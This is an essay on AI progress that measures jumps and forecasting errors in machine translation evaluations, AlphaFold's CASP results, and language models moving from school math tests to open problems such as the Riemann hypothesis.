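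Toral and colleagues noticed a flaw in the Chinese test text, half of whose 2,001 sentences had originally been written in English. Translators had put them into Chinese for the competition, and Microsoft's system was translating them back. Translated text tends to be plainer than original writing, and by one measure the vocabulary of the original Chinese was 13% more varied. Five bilingual raters then ranked the translations, reading the sentences in order with the ones before and after visible. The team used the rankings to calculate a strength score for each translator, much as chess ratings are calculated from game results. On text first written in Chinese, the human translation scored 1.94 and Microsoft's system scored 1.20. On text first written in English, the machine scored 1.06 and the human translation 0.77, a difference that was not significant.

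The raters' training also mattered. On original Chinese text, the two professional translators scored the human translation above the machine translation, 2.25 to 1.20. Three language-technology researchers without translation training scored them 1.32 to 0.94, a gap too small to show which was better. The professionals also agreed with each other more often, so they were probably seeing real differences that the researchers missed.

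Microsoft defined parity as a particular test detecting no difference, so a more sensitive test sets a higher standard for the machine. Collecting more ratings of single sentences would not have exposed the problem, because a rater who sees only one sentence can't notice that an app's name has changed since the previous one. News readers read whole articles, so the stricter test also better matched the purpose of the translation.

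Neither re-test was large, and the professionals often disagreed with each other. But an independent case produced a similar result. At WMT in 2018, a system translating English into Czech scored significantly higher than the human reference. The organisers then switched to texts originally written in English and let raters see the surrounding document. Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* that in 2019 the human translation was significantly better than the same system.

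That later paper also shows how much the comparison depends on the translator. The researchers bought a second professional translation of the Chinese articles, which an editor had polished heavily to improve the English. Raters thought it read far better than the machine's version, but they had no significant preference between the two on accuracy. A bilingual member of the team then checked 150 sentences without knowing who or what had translated them. The machine had made at least one error in 118 of them, the polished translation had errors in 103, and Microsoft's professional had made errors in 81. Since even the best of the three had errors in more than half the sentences, a few mistakes like misreading "pen" can't show that machines fall short of professionals.

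### How the human translations have ranked since 2022

WMT now has trained annotators mark each error in a translation and grade its severity. Several of these evaluations included the human reference as an entry, and the annotators marked it like the others. Kim and colleagues collected the human reference's rank in nine of these evaluations.

| Year | Languages | Rank of the human reference | Share of its segments with an error |
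|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | English to German | 1st and 3rd of 16 (two references) | 30% |
| 2022 | English to Russian | 1st of 16 | 41% |
| 2022 | English to Chinese | 1st of 13 | 86% |
| 2023 | English to German | 1st of 13 | 59% |
| 2023 | Hebrew to English | 1st of 13 | 30% |
| 2023 | Chinese to English | 12th of 16 | 87% |
| 2024 | English to German | 6th and 9th of 19 (two references) | 42% |
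| 2024 | English to Spanish | 8th of 15 | 19% |
| 2024 | Japanese to Chinese | 2nd of 15 | 32% |

A human translation came first in five of the six evaluations of 2022 and 2023, and in none of the three in 2024. With more than a dozen machines competing, one might finish ahead of an equally good human by luck, which could explain the Japanese result. Luck is a poor explanation for German and Spanish, where at least five systems beat every human entry.

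The ranks don't show how large the gaps were. Nor do the shares of segments with errors, because annotators were stricter in some languages than in others. The Spanish reference had the fewest faulty segments of all and finished eighth, while the 2022 Chinese reference had errors in 86% of its segments and finished first. *REBEAL*'s subtitle, "Human References Are No Longer the Best Translation", is accurate if "reference" means the translation that the organisers happened to buy. A careful specialist with plenty of time might still beat every machine, but for most customers the realistic alternative to a machine is an ordinary commissioned translation.

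By 2026, the ordinary tests had become too easy to measure much. Zouhar and colleagues give a typical item from that year's WMT, a horse trainer's comments after a race, and note that the errors annotators marked in its Czech translations were mostly matters of taste. They therefore collected harder examples. Between May and September 2026, contributors submitted 3,456 examples in 109 languages, each with a correct translation and one or more rules describing the mistake to avoid. Each example was tested on up to ten systems and qualified only if no more than two translated it without breaking a rule. Another speaker of both languages then checked that an expert translator could reasonably be expected to translate it correctly.

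The main test had 911 examples, and Google's Gemma 4 model checked the translations against the rules. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 44% of the examples, GPT-5.6 Sol 35%, GPT-5.6 Luna 21% and Google Translate 3%. The human translations passed 99%. These figures are weak evidence of everyday quality. Contributors chose the examples because machines failed on them, and the person who wrote the rules for each example also wrote its human translation.

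In a smaller and fairer test of the systems, 22 bilingual annotators scored translations of 317 of the examples, at first without seeing the rules. They gave the human translations 81 points out of 100, Gemini 3.1 Pro 77 and Google Translate 39. After reading the rules, they raised the human translations to 91 and lowered Gemini to 68. So even on sentences chosen to be hard for machines, bilingual readers who hadn't seen the rules found only a small difference between the best system and a human translator. Either the annotators had overlooked serious errors or the contributors had exaggerated them, and probably both.

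The most common sources of difficulty were metaphors (1,082 examples), references to a particular culture (986) and words with several senses (946). Most systems translated the Italian for "How do you say 'formaggio' in English?" as "How do you say cheese in English?", which makes the question pointless. In a Korean dialogue, they had a shopkeeper address an elderly customer as "Grandma", which is polite in Korean but suggests a relative in English. When the researchers put the rules into the prompt, the average pass rate of the language models they tested rose from 7% to 90%. When the models wrote their own rules first, it rose only to 13%. Some rules reveal the answer, so the rise to 90% overstates the models' knowledge, but it suggests that they often fail because they do not recognize that a sentence is difficult.

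### Uses that did not wait for parity

In October 2017 the free services of Microsoft and Google scored 12 to 14 points below a professional translator on Microsoft's test, and millions of people were already using such services. Many of them would never have paid a translator to read a web page or a message from a stranger, so their alternative to a rough translation was no translation. Researchers had anticipated such uses decades earlier. In 1953 Bar-Hillel distinguished translation proper from scanning a foreign text to find out whether it was worth translating carefully. In 1959 Masterman answered the argument about the pen by proposing a lower goal, fully automatic translation that was "reasonably idiomatic". The quality needed for these uses was far below parity with human translators, and free services reached it first.

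Professional translation also changed before machines reached parity. In 1960, Bar-Hillel advised pairing a machine with a human editor and reducing the human's share of the work as machine time became cheaper. By 2020, according to Läubli and colleagues, people were doing many translation jobs by correcting machine drafts, sometimes without telling the customer. Hassan and colleagues found that crowd workers hired to translate often used an online translation service instead, and did not always correct the result.

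Microsoft's scores show how quickly the value of such corrections can change. Correcting Google Translate's output raised its score by about 13 points, but the corrected text still scored nearly two points lower than the uncorrected output of Microsoft's new system. An editor can add a lot to a weak draft, but once the draft is as good as the editor's own work, the remaining task is to find rare mistakes in text that reads well. This is hard to do, and annotators at first missed the traps in the Last Translation Benchmark.

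The price has fallen further than the error rate. In the late 1950s, translating Russian into English in the United States cost one to three cents a word. In 2026, Zouhar and colleagues paid about 20 cents to have a language model translate a thousand examples averaging 20 words each, or a thousandth of a cent per word. That is 1,000 to 3,000 times cheaper, before allowing for inflation.

The effect on translators' employment depends on how much more translation people buy at lower prices. If correcting a machine draft takes two thirds as long as translating from scratch, people have to buy half as much again to keep the same number of translators busy. If it takes one third as long, they have to buy three times as much. Pay per word falls with the time needed unless translators can also charge for taking responsibility for the text. They can do this most easily when one wrong sentence could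 cause serious harm, as in a contract or a medical leaflet. Average quality scores are least informative for such texts, and Zouhar and colleagues suggest that a single critical failure may destroy a user's trust.

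## Was protein structure prediction a steady climb or a leap?

The best score on the hardest proteins barely changed for about ten years, then rose quickly from 2014 to 2018. It jumped by half in 2020, when DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted structures about as accurate as those from laboratory experiments. That jump equaled anywhere from about two to more than ten years of earlier progress, depending on the baseline.

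A protein is a chain of amino acids, or residues, that folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. In 1972 the biochemist Christian Anfinsen proposed that a protein's sequence, the order of its residues, should be enough to determine its shape, so a computer might in principle predict the shape from the sequence. Measuring a shape in the laboratory takes months to years. According to DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020), the public Protein Data Bank then held about 170,000 structures, while biologists knew the sequences of 180 million proteins.

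### The contest and its score

Since 1994, research groups have tested their methods every two years in a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction). According to the organisers' paper, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021), laboratories supply the sequences of proteins whose structures they have just solved, or are about to solve, and have not made public. Participants usually have three weeks to send in predictions, and independent assessors compare these with the measured structures. Nobody can train on the answers, so CASP is a cleaner record than most tests of AI. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* notes that a CASP target is usually harder to predict than a new structure picked at random. The hardest class, "free modelling", consists of proteins with no detectable relative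 among the known structures, so a program can't start from a relative's shape as it can for the others.

The main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. A program lays the predicted chain over the measured one and finds the percentage of residues that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide). The score is the average of the four:

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

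Suppose a chain has 200 residues, of which 120 are within 1 ångström, 160 within 2, 184 within 4 and 196 within 8. The percentages are 60, 80, 92 and 98, and the score is their average, 82.5. A score above about 50 usually means the overall fold is right.

The organisers treated a score of about 90 as comparable to experiment because experiments have errors too. A score of 90 corresponds to a typical error of about 1.5 ångströms. In earlier contests, the best scores levelled off at around 90 even for the easiest proteins, where predictors could copy the structure of a close relative.

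The limit was never exact, and in 2020 the best predictions for the easiest proteins reached about 95. By then some of the remaining disagreement came from the experiments, just as some of the measured error in speech recognition came from the Switchboard transcripts. In seven proteins where the best predictions differed from the measured structure over small regions, an assessor found that 64 of the 105 residues involved lay close to a neighbouring molecule in the crystal. The crystal had probably bent those residues out of their natural positions.

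### Measuring the jump

In the 1990s, researchers proposed using evolution to find which residues touch. If two residues are in contact and one mutates, a matching mutation in the other often follows, so pairs that change together across related proteins are probably close in space. From 2000 to 2014, only about 20% of the most confident contact predictions in CASP were right, with little improvement even though the number of known sequences grew enormously. Better statistics raised the figure to nearly 50% in 2016, and deep neural networks raised it to around 70% in 2018.

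DeepMind first entered in 2018 and won. Its first AlphaFold scored 58 on the hardest class, about six points ahead of the next team, according to *Fortune*'s *In a major scientific breakthrough, A.I. predicts the exact shape of proteins* (2020). In 2020 AlphaFold 2 had a median of 92.4 over all targets and 87.0 on the hardest class, about 26 points ahead of its nearest competitor. The gap also appears on another measure, which runs from 0 to 1, where *Protein Structure Prediction* gives AlphaFold 2 an average of 0.84 on the hardest class and the next best group 0.61.

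The rise from 58 to 87 was a gain of 29 points in two years. Converting that gain into years of progress requires an earlier rate, and the best source for one is *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (AlQuraishi, 2018), a blog post by a biologist who competed in the 2018 round. AlQuraishi calculated that the 2018 gain was about 1.8 times the average gain per contest between 2012 and 2016, and that if the faster pace held, scores would reach about 85 in four years. These figures imply that scores rose by nearly 7 points a year at the faster pace and by an average of nearly 4 points a year before that.

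| Baseline for the hardest class | Points per year | Years of progress in 29 points | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of the 2018 contest | 6.8 | 4.3 | 2 years |
| Average, 2012–2016 | 3.8 | 7.7 | 6 years |
| Average, 1994–2018, counting the first score as zero | 2.4 | 12 | 10 years |
| The flat decade before 2012 | about 0 | no finite number | no finite number |

These figures are rough because they mix means with medians and the targets change from one contest to the next. AlQuraishi advised taking the rates "with a mountainful of salt". The third row is a minimum, because even random guesses score above zero and a higher starting score would make the average pace slower.

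The jump reaches AI Impacts' ten-year mark only when measured against the longer baselines. But the score is capped at 100, which limits how large a jump can look. At the 2012–2016 pace, even a perfect score in 2020 would have counted as a discontinuity of only nine years. If a test is already more than half solved, a forecaster may be waiting for a ten-year jump that is arithmetically impossible.

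The other teams' progress provides another baseline. Their best score rose from about 52 in 2018 to 61 in 2020, and at that pace it would have reached 87 around 2026. *High-accuracy protein structure prediction in CASP14* reports that the second-best method of 2020 outperformed the best of 2018, so the other teams were improving too.

### Method, computing power or data?

The 2018 version of AlphaFold worked in two stages. A convolutional network, of the type used to recognise images, estimated the likely distance between each pair of residues. A separate procedure then searched for a shape that fitted those estimates. The network could not learn from mistakes made in the second stage.

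AlphaFold 2 was a new design that went from the sequence to the position of every atom except hydrogen in one network. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes the steps:

1. The program searches databases for related proteins and lines up their sequences in a table. It also looks for known structures that might serve as a starting point.
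2. The network keeps a second table with an entry for every pair of residues. It passes information back and forth between the two tables in 48 successive blocks. An operation called attention lets each entry draw on distant entries, where a convolution mainly combines neighbouring ones.
3. The network adjusts the pairs in triangles. If residue A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C. Earlier methods could predict sets of distances that no real object could have.
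4. A final module places all the residues at a single point and moves and turns each as a free-floating piece until they form a structure. The network then takes its own output as input and repeats the process.
5. For each residue, the network also estimates how accurate its prediction is.

Training adjusted all these stages together to reduce errors in the final structure. Jumper and colleagues removed components one at a time and found that many contributed to accuracy. In his 2024 Nobel lecture, Jumper showed a slide with the answer "All of it" to the question of which parts mattered.

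Additional training data can explain little of the gain over 2018. AlphaFold 2 learned from structures released by 30 April 2018, just before that year's contest, so nearly all its structural data was already public when the first AlphaFold scored 58. Its rivals in 2020 could use the same archive and scored about 61 on the hardest class.

Computing power explains little more. The main training run took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's specialised chips, which DeepMind equated to 100 to 200 graphics processors and called modest by the standards of large AI models. Kryshtafovych and colleagues thought that the other participants together probably had far more computers and people than DeepMind, though split among competing groups. The figures for the final run exclude the computing used on designs that failed. AlQuraishi thought that DeepMind had found its 2018 method only because it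 had the staff and machines to try ideas quickly, and the same was presumably true of the new method. But David Baker's academic group reported similar accuracy within a year of DeepMind outlining that method, so the rivals had mainly lacked the ideas.

The ideas depended on the data, however. When Jumper and colleagues removed two databases that include sequences from environmental samples such as soil and seawater, the average score fell by 6.1 points, and the scores for a few proteins fell by more than 20. Accuracy dropped sharply for proteins with fewer than about 30 known relatives, while relatives beyond the first hundred or so added little.

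RNA is a related molecule that also folds, but the archive has far fewer RNA structures to learn from. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025), the review of the 2024 contest, found that deep learning still did no better on RNA than older methods, and that both did very badly when no related structure was known. The shortage of data is the most likely reason. Data also mattered in *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng and colleagues, 2026), where general-purpose coding agents, a much newer kind of system, did reasonably well at the same task with access to sequence and structure databases and much worse without it.

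The 2020 jump came from a change in method, which decades of public data and affordable computing made possible. Scaling up the 2018 network would probably not have produced it.

### What forecasters expected

Few people in the field expected the result so soon. Venki Ramakrishnan, then president of the Royal Society, said it came "decades before many people in the field would have predicted". *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, by a group that took part in the 2020 contest, reports that the assessor Nick Grishin saw the anonymous predictions that summer and concluded that their makers either were close to solving the problem or had "cheated somehow".

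In 2008 the contest's organisers added a category for refining predictions, because they believed that methods based on data would hit a limit and that only simulating the forces between atoms could reach atomic accuracy. They were wrong. In 2020 no refined prediction came near the accuracy that AlphaFold 2 achieved directly.

At the end of 2018, a forecaster who extrapolated the latest pace would have expected a score of 87 in about 2022. Using the 2012–2016 average would have given about 2026, and using the average since 1994 would have given 2030 or later. The latest pace deserved the most weight because, by AlQuraishi's account, scores had risen about as much between 2014 and 2016 as they did in 2018, so it was not a single lucky result. DeepMind's 2018 method also looked unfinished, since halfway through the contest the team had switched to a much simpler way of folding the chain.

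AlQuraishi had made the four-year projection but distrusted it, because new structures were not arriving any faster and a company with DeepMind's engineers could join the field only once. AlQuraishi thought the trend would probably not continue without "new conceptual breakthroughs". It did need them, and they came within two years. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, written after the 2020 contest, AlQuraishi still judged the 2018 result to be within the normal range of academic progress, but not the 2020 result.

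So the 2018 result should have changed most forecasters' expectations more than it did. A reasonable forecast would have been that near-experimental accuracy would most likely come at the 2022 or 2024 contest, with a modest chance of 2020. Forecasters could have anticipated the 2018 gain from the narrower trend in contact accuracy, but that trend would not have helped them predict the 2020 gain, because contact accuracy did not improve between 2018 and 2020.

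The forecasting site Metaculus asked whether there would be a breakthrough in protein structure prediction before 2031, with a score of 90 as the threshold. Metaculus' *Are We Surprised by AI Milestones?*, an essay written after the 2020 contest, reports that forecasters were almost certain it would happen and rates protein folding as no surprise. This is weak evidence of foresight because AlphaFold 2 had already reached 87 and, as the essay explains, forecasters could no longer be surprised by the time the question was asked.

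Whether AlphaFold 2 passed 90 also depends on how the question is worded. Its median over all targets was above 90, but the essay uses the 87 on the hardest class. Some of that shortfall may be due to the experimental data, which was of lower quality for most of the hardest proteins in 2020. A program might have needed better data to be compared against to pass 90 on those proteins.

Forecasters then made the opposite mistake. In Metaculus' *Will an Alphabet company win the general category for protein structure prediction* (2021), they gave a 90% chance that a company owned by Google's parent would win in 2022. DeepMind did not enter. Other groups using its methods still dominated the contest, so forecasting accuracy would have been much safer than forecasting the winner.

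### What changed in kind

AlphaFold 2 gave biologists a usable structure for almost any protein they looked up. In July 2022 DeepMind released predictions for nearly all catalogued proteins, more than 200 million of them. Experimenters had taken half a century to produce fewer than 200,000 structures, whereas AlphaFold 2 can predict the structure of a 384-residue protein in about a minute on one graphics processor. A newer program, ESMFold2, has since generated a much larger open atlas, which Callaway and Naddaf (2026) describe in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*.

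Predictions needed reliable error estimates as well as accuracy, because a biologist with no experimental structure to compare them with has to know which ones to trust. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, CASP participants predicted the structures of ten of the coronavirus's proteins and used a range of independent programs to pick out the best predictions. Experimenters later solved two of the structures, and DeepMind's predictions proved by far the most accurate. Only one of the selection programs had ranked a DeepMind prediction first, and for only one of the ten proteins. AlphaFold 2's own error estimates, by contrast, were very accurate.

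The predictions also sped up experiments. An X-ray pattern from a crystal lacks part of the information needed to reconstruct the molecule, but an accurate enough prediction of its shape can supply the rest. During the 2020 contest, researchers used the predictions to solve three difficult structures in this way. Andrei Lupas, one of the assessors, told DeepMind that his team had solved a structure it had been stuck on for nearly a decade. The first AlphaFold had usually got the overall fold right, but this kind of work needs finer detail, so for many proteins the accuracy needed lay between the 2018 and 2020 levels.

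Experimenters still have plenty of work. The Innovation Growth Lab (2025) found that researchers who build on AlphaFold 2 submit experimental structures at a rate 45–49% higher than a baseline of other structural biology research. Part of that difference may exist because productive laboratories were quicker to adopt the program.

### What did not

AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's final shape but not how the chain folds into it. Some scientists therefore deny that it solved the "protein folding problem", which for them includes the folding process. Kryshtafovych and colleagues reply that one old reason for studying folding pathways was the mistaken belief that a chain could never find its shape without a specific route. They argue that the chain loses energy as it folds, and that this guides it well enough. They concede that nobody knows exactly what the network has learned about the physics.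 Whether the problem is solved depends on whether it includes the folding process, and the contest has only ever tested predictions of the final shape.

Many proteins also change shape as they work. The 2024 contest had ten targets that each had several distinct shapes. The assessors counted five partial successes, and only one included an accurate structure for a shape nobody had seen before. CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment*, the announcement of the 2026 round, makes molecules that change shape a major area of expansion.

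Most proteins work in groups, and predictions of these complexes leapt in accuracy in 2022, when teams applied AlphaFold's methods to them. Progress then slowed. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that in 2024 the leading teams predicted only slightly more than half of the complexes to high accuracy. Antibodies bound to their targets are especially difficult, probably because the two molecules did not evolve together, so there are no matching mutations to learn from. Scores for single proteins also hardly changed between 2022 and 2024, but probably because most predictions already agree with experiment as closely as experimental error allows.

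The latest contest ended with a meeting in Rome in November 2026. In a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, Mao and Yang (2026) write that a team from Nankai University and the supercomputing centre in Tianjin came first in several categories, including complexes of immune proteins, by running several prediction programs and choosing among their results. The rankings do not show how closely the winning predictions matched structures determined by experiment.

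Drug development has changed least. Chemists need to know how a candidate drug sits in its target protein and how tightly it binds. In a 2024 test, AlphaFold 3, the successor to AlphaFold 2, placed about half of the molecules accurately enough for chemists to use, on proteins that were already well studied. Predictions of binding strength were poor. They put roughly 71% of pairs of molecules in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. These predictions did not improve when the organisers gave participants the true structures and let them try again, so even a perfect structure would not have solved this problem. A drug that binds well also still has to go through years of trials in patients.

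## How did language models go from school mathematics to open problems?

In 2021 the best language models solved fewer than one in ten high-school competition problems. Five years later, AI systems were solving famous open problems, sometimes alone and sometimes with guidance from mathematicians. Several programs contributed to this progress, unlike in protein structure prediction, where AlphaFold 2 was decisive. Exam scores rose quickly throughout, but few forecasters expected AI to solve open problems so soon.

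### From exams to research

In 2021, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released MATH, a test made up of problems from American high-school competitions. The best model solved about 7% of them. Google's Minerva, a language model with extra training on scientific and mathematical text, reached 50% the next year. By late 2024 the leading models scored close to full marks, and the research group Epoch AI introduced a much harder test, FrontierMath. Its several hundred problems can take a specialist hours or days, but each has an answer that a computer can check.

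| Date | Test | Best AI result |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | MATH | about 7% |
| 2022 | MATH | 50% |
| November 2024 | FrontierMath | under 2% |
| July 2025 | International Mathematical Olympiad | gold medal |
| End of 2025 | FrontierMath | 40% |
| July 2026 | International Mathematical Olympiad | full marks |
| September 2026 | FrontierMath | 94% |

The last two FrontierMath scores come from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), a review of recent AI forecasts. The Olympiad is a contest for the world's best school students, who must write full proofs. All the models that won gold in 2025 failed that year's hardest problem, but several systems solved every problem a year later, as Cotra notes on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026).

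Progress on open problems was harder to judge at first. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician, keeps a list of questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), 111 of them went from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but in some cases people had only found or confirmed a solution from years earlier.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a counterexample to one of Erdős's better-known conjectures, which dates from 1946 and concerns how many pairs in a set of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Many mathematicians considered this the most significant AI result so far, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The month AI conquered math* lists two more refutations from late July, of conjectures 30 and 153 years old. On 1 August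 OpenAI announced ten further results. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes the company's estimate that finding all ten solutions would cost about $2,000 at its public prices.

In September, OpenAI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each in 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's agents proved that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Awan (2026) reports in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* that this took them 88 hours. The proof is 166 pages long and took at least $15 million worth of computing to produce, according to Aaronson (2026) in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*. It built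 on an approach by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. OpenAI and another mathematician, Tristan Buckmaster, disagree about how much it owed to Buckmaster's recent work.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems, produced with an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company considered 63% of the problems fully solved and had solved special cases of another 27%. Almost every result came from one agent and one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

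The Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, was proved on 20 November. It concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The hypothesis is that every zero, apart from the known ones at the negative even integers, has a real part of exactly ½. One of OpenAI's October papers had already proved that none has a real part above 7/8; before then, nobody had ruled out zeros in a strip of any fixed width. The October result limits the error in the standard estimate of how many primes lie below x to roughly x^(7/8), and the full hypothesis limits it to roughly x^(1/2). For x = 10²⁴, the limit falls from about 10²¹ to about 10¹².

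Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof of the full Riemann hypothesis with the company's Claude models. In his account, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he steered Claude towards combining two ideas that had worked together in a simpler setting. He recalls that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline begins with one of OpenAI's October announcements and ends six weeks later.

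### Counting the solved problems

Individual results could be lucky picks, so a count over a list of problems is better evidence. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, some by AI and some by people with heavy AI help. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for one year was four.

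By this count, half a year brought at least 34 years of progress at the old rate, a discontinuity of more than 33 years. AI Impacts' older study, *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, used conjectures from Wikipedia to estimate that half of notable conjectures are resolved within about a century. At that rate, resolving 32 out of 100 would take about 56 years. AI Impacts warns of biases in its sample, but the jump is well above the ten-year mark in both comparisons.

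Counting mentions, as djbinder does, favours problems with well-known names. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) has language models compare pairs of problems and judge which matters more. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's October papers alone covered 90 of the 500 problems, or 18%. Neither ranking is authoritative, but the change does not depend on djbinder's way of choosing problems.

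Counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results on the 300 most-mentioned problems, djbinder found, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. The share in the October papers was also about a fifth, 78 out of 372. After the summer of 2026, it had been reasonable to think that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples, because the results on unit distances and the two old conjectures from July were all counterexamples. A single counterexample refutes a general claim, and a machine that can search through many candidates is well suited to finding one.

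### What forecasters expected

In a December 2024 survey, over 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems. Todd reports that their median answer was about 2054. The first such solution came 21 months after the survey.

Todd had put the chance of such a result by December 2027 at 7%. The survey respondents' median of 2054 also implies about 7% by the end of 2027, if the chance is the same every year. So Todd, who was more optimistic than most forecasters about exam scores, largely agreed with them about open problems. One event can't show that a 7% forecast was unreasonable, but Todd calls it "woefully off" and attributes it to underestimating how fast FrontierMath scores would rise and overestimating the gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

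The exam forecast was also too low. Todd expected scores on FrontierMath to reach 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. They passed 32% a year early and had nearly reached 97% by September 2026.

Cotra did better in January 2026, giving an 80% chance that AI would solve the hardest Olympiad problem that year and a 20% chance that it would write a paper good enough for a top journal or conference. AI had solved the Olympiad problem by August. Cotra judged the paper milestone "beaten in spirit" because the mathematics was good enough, although several people doubted that AI agents could explain it well enough to write the paper unaided. Across games, videos, logistics and mathematics, Cotra's milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than expected. Mathematics was furthest ahead, while in logistics no AI agent had yet organised a wedding.

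Forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis were too late even after the October results. In July, forecasters on Metaculus expected a solution in the 2040s, and just before the proof they expected one around 2035. Mowshowitz points out that many of them rarely update their answers, so the site's figure lagged behind what an attentive forecaster would have said, though that forecast would also have been years too late. After the proof, bettors' estimate of the chance that P versus NP, another Millennium problem, would be settled before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%, which Mowshowitz considers an overreaction.

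A few people had expected fast progress. Todd credits Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, with predicting it in July 2025, when the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". More generally, Todd finds that AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, as the advances they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

### Why exam scores gave so little warning

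Some forecasters misread the scores themselves. Todd admits he treated a rise from 10% to 12% as equal to one from 2% to 4%. If progress is steady on a logarithmic curve, the rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%. Comparing scores by ratio stops working near the top of a test, because a score of 60% can't double, but comparing the odds of a right answer avoids this problem. A score of 2% means one right answer for every 49 wrong ones, 40% means two for every three, and 94% means 47 for every three. The odds on FrontierMath therefore grew at least 33-fold in the 13 months or so to the end of 2025 and another 24-fold in the following nine. They rose quickly throughout, even though the score in percentage points seemed to rise slowly and then jump.

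This explains why people failed to predict the exam scores, but not why they didn't foresee the success on open problems. Someone who predicted a score of 94% on FrontierMath could still have expected very little success in research.

#### The gap between exams and open problems

In an interview for Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, the mathematician Daniel Litt took Olympiad gold as a good baseline for the hardest problems AI could solve. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a separate test made up of unsolved problems, which Epoch sorts by significance on mathematicians' advice. By August 2026, AI had solved only three of the 50, mostly less interesting ones, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. OpenAI's 372 results in October came from attempts at about 4,000 problems. If 63% of those results are full solutions, the success rate was about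 6%, while the best FrontierMath score at the time was 94%.

The gap was real, but its size was misleading. Solving 6% of 4,000 problems would be a failing score in an exam, but if the problems are open, it means more than 230 have been solved, and in research people count the successes and mostly forget the failures. Forecasters should therefore have asked when AI would solve a small share of the open problems, which happens long before it can solve a typical one.

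A proof also has to be complete. Mathematicians give little credit for an argument that fails at the last step, so completeness is a threshold, as range was for aeroplanes crossing the Atlantic.

The gap in originality may have been narrower than people thought. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collects mathematicians' responses to the October papers. Roman Sauer recognised a favourite trick from his own work in the solutions to two unrelated problems and called them "deeply creative". Leech and colleagues note that the 7/8 paper describes its main contribution as making two existing methods work together. Applying known ideas in unexpected places is a large part of human research too, and a model that has read most of the literature is well placed to do it.

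#### Automatic checking

Lean is a language for writing proofs in enough detail for a program to check every step. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines of Lean, and that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. If errors occurred independently from line to line, an author working without any checking could average no more than one mistake per 25 million lines to have an even chance of getting all 17 million right.

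Volunteers confirmed the proof within a day. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, dozens of people compiled the code, and two tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement. Several independent checkers then accepted the proof, including two that come with proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

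This kind of checking was essential for a proof too long for anyone to read, but less important for most of the October results. Only 42% of them came with a complete Lean proof, and within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three and repaired 14 others. The model must have been able to write long, mostly correct arguments without a Lean proof of the final result, although automatic checks may have helped to train it.

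Proofs are easy to check, which also helps explain why mathematics advanced faster than Cotra's other categories. A company can generate a thousand proofs and discard the bad ones, but it can't do the same with a task like organizing a wedding. Cotra chose the milestones partly because they were easy to specify, and notes that this makes them easier for AI systems too.

#### Many attempts

If each attempt at a problem has an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one solution. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes. But single attempts produced nearly all the October results, and Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each cost $100 to $1,000. Running many agents on one problem may have been necessary for the hardest cases, but it can't explain the other results.

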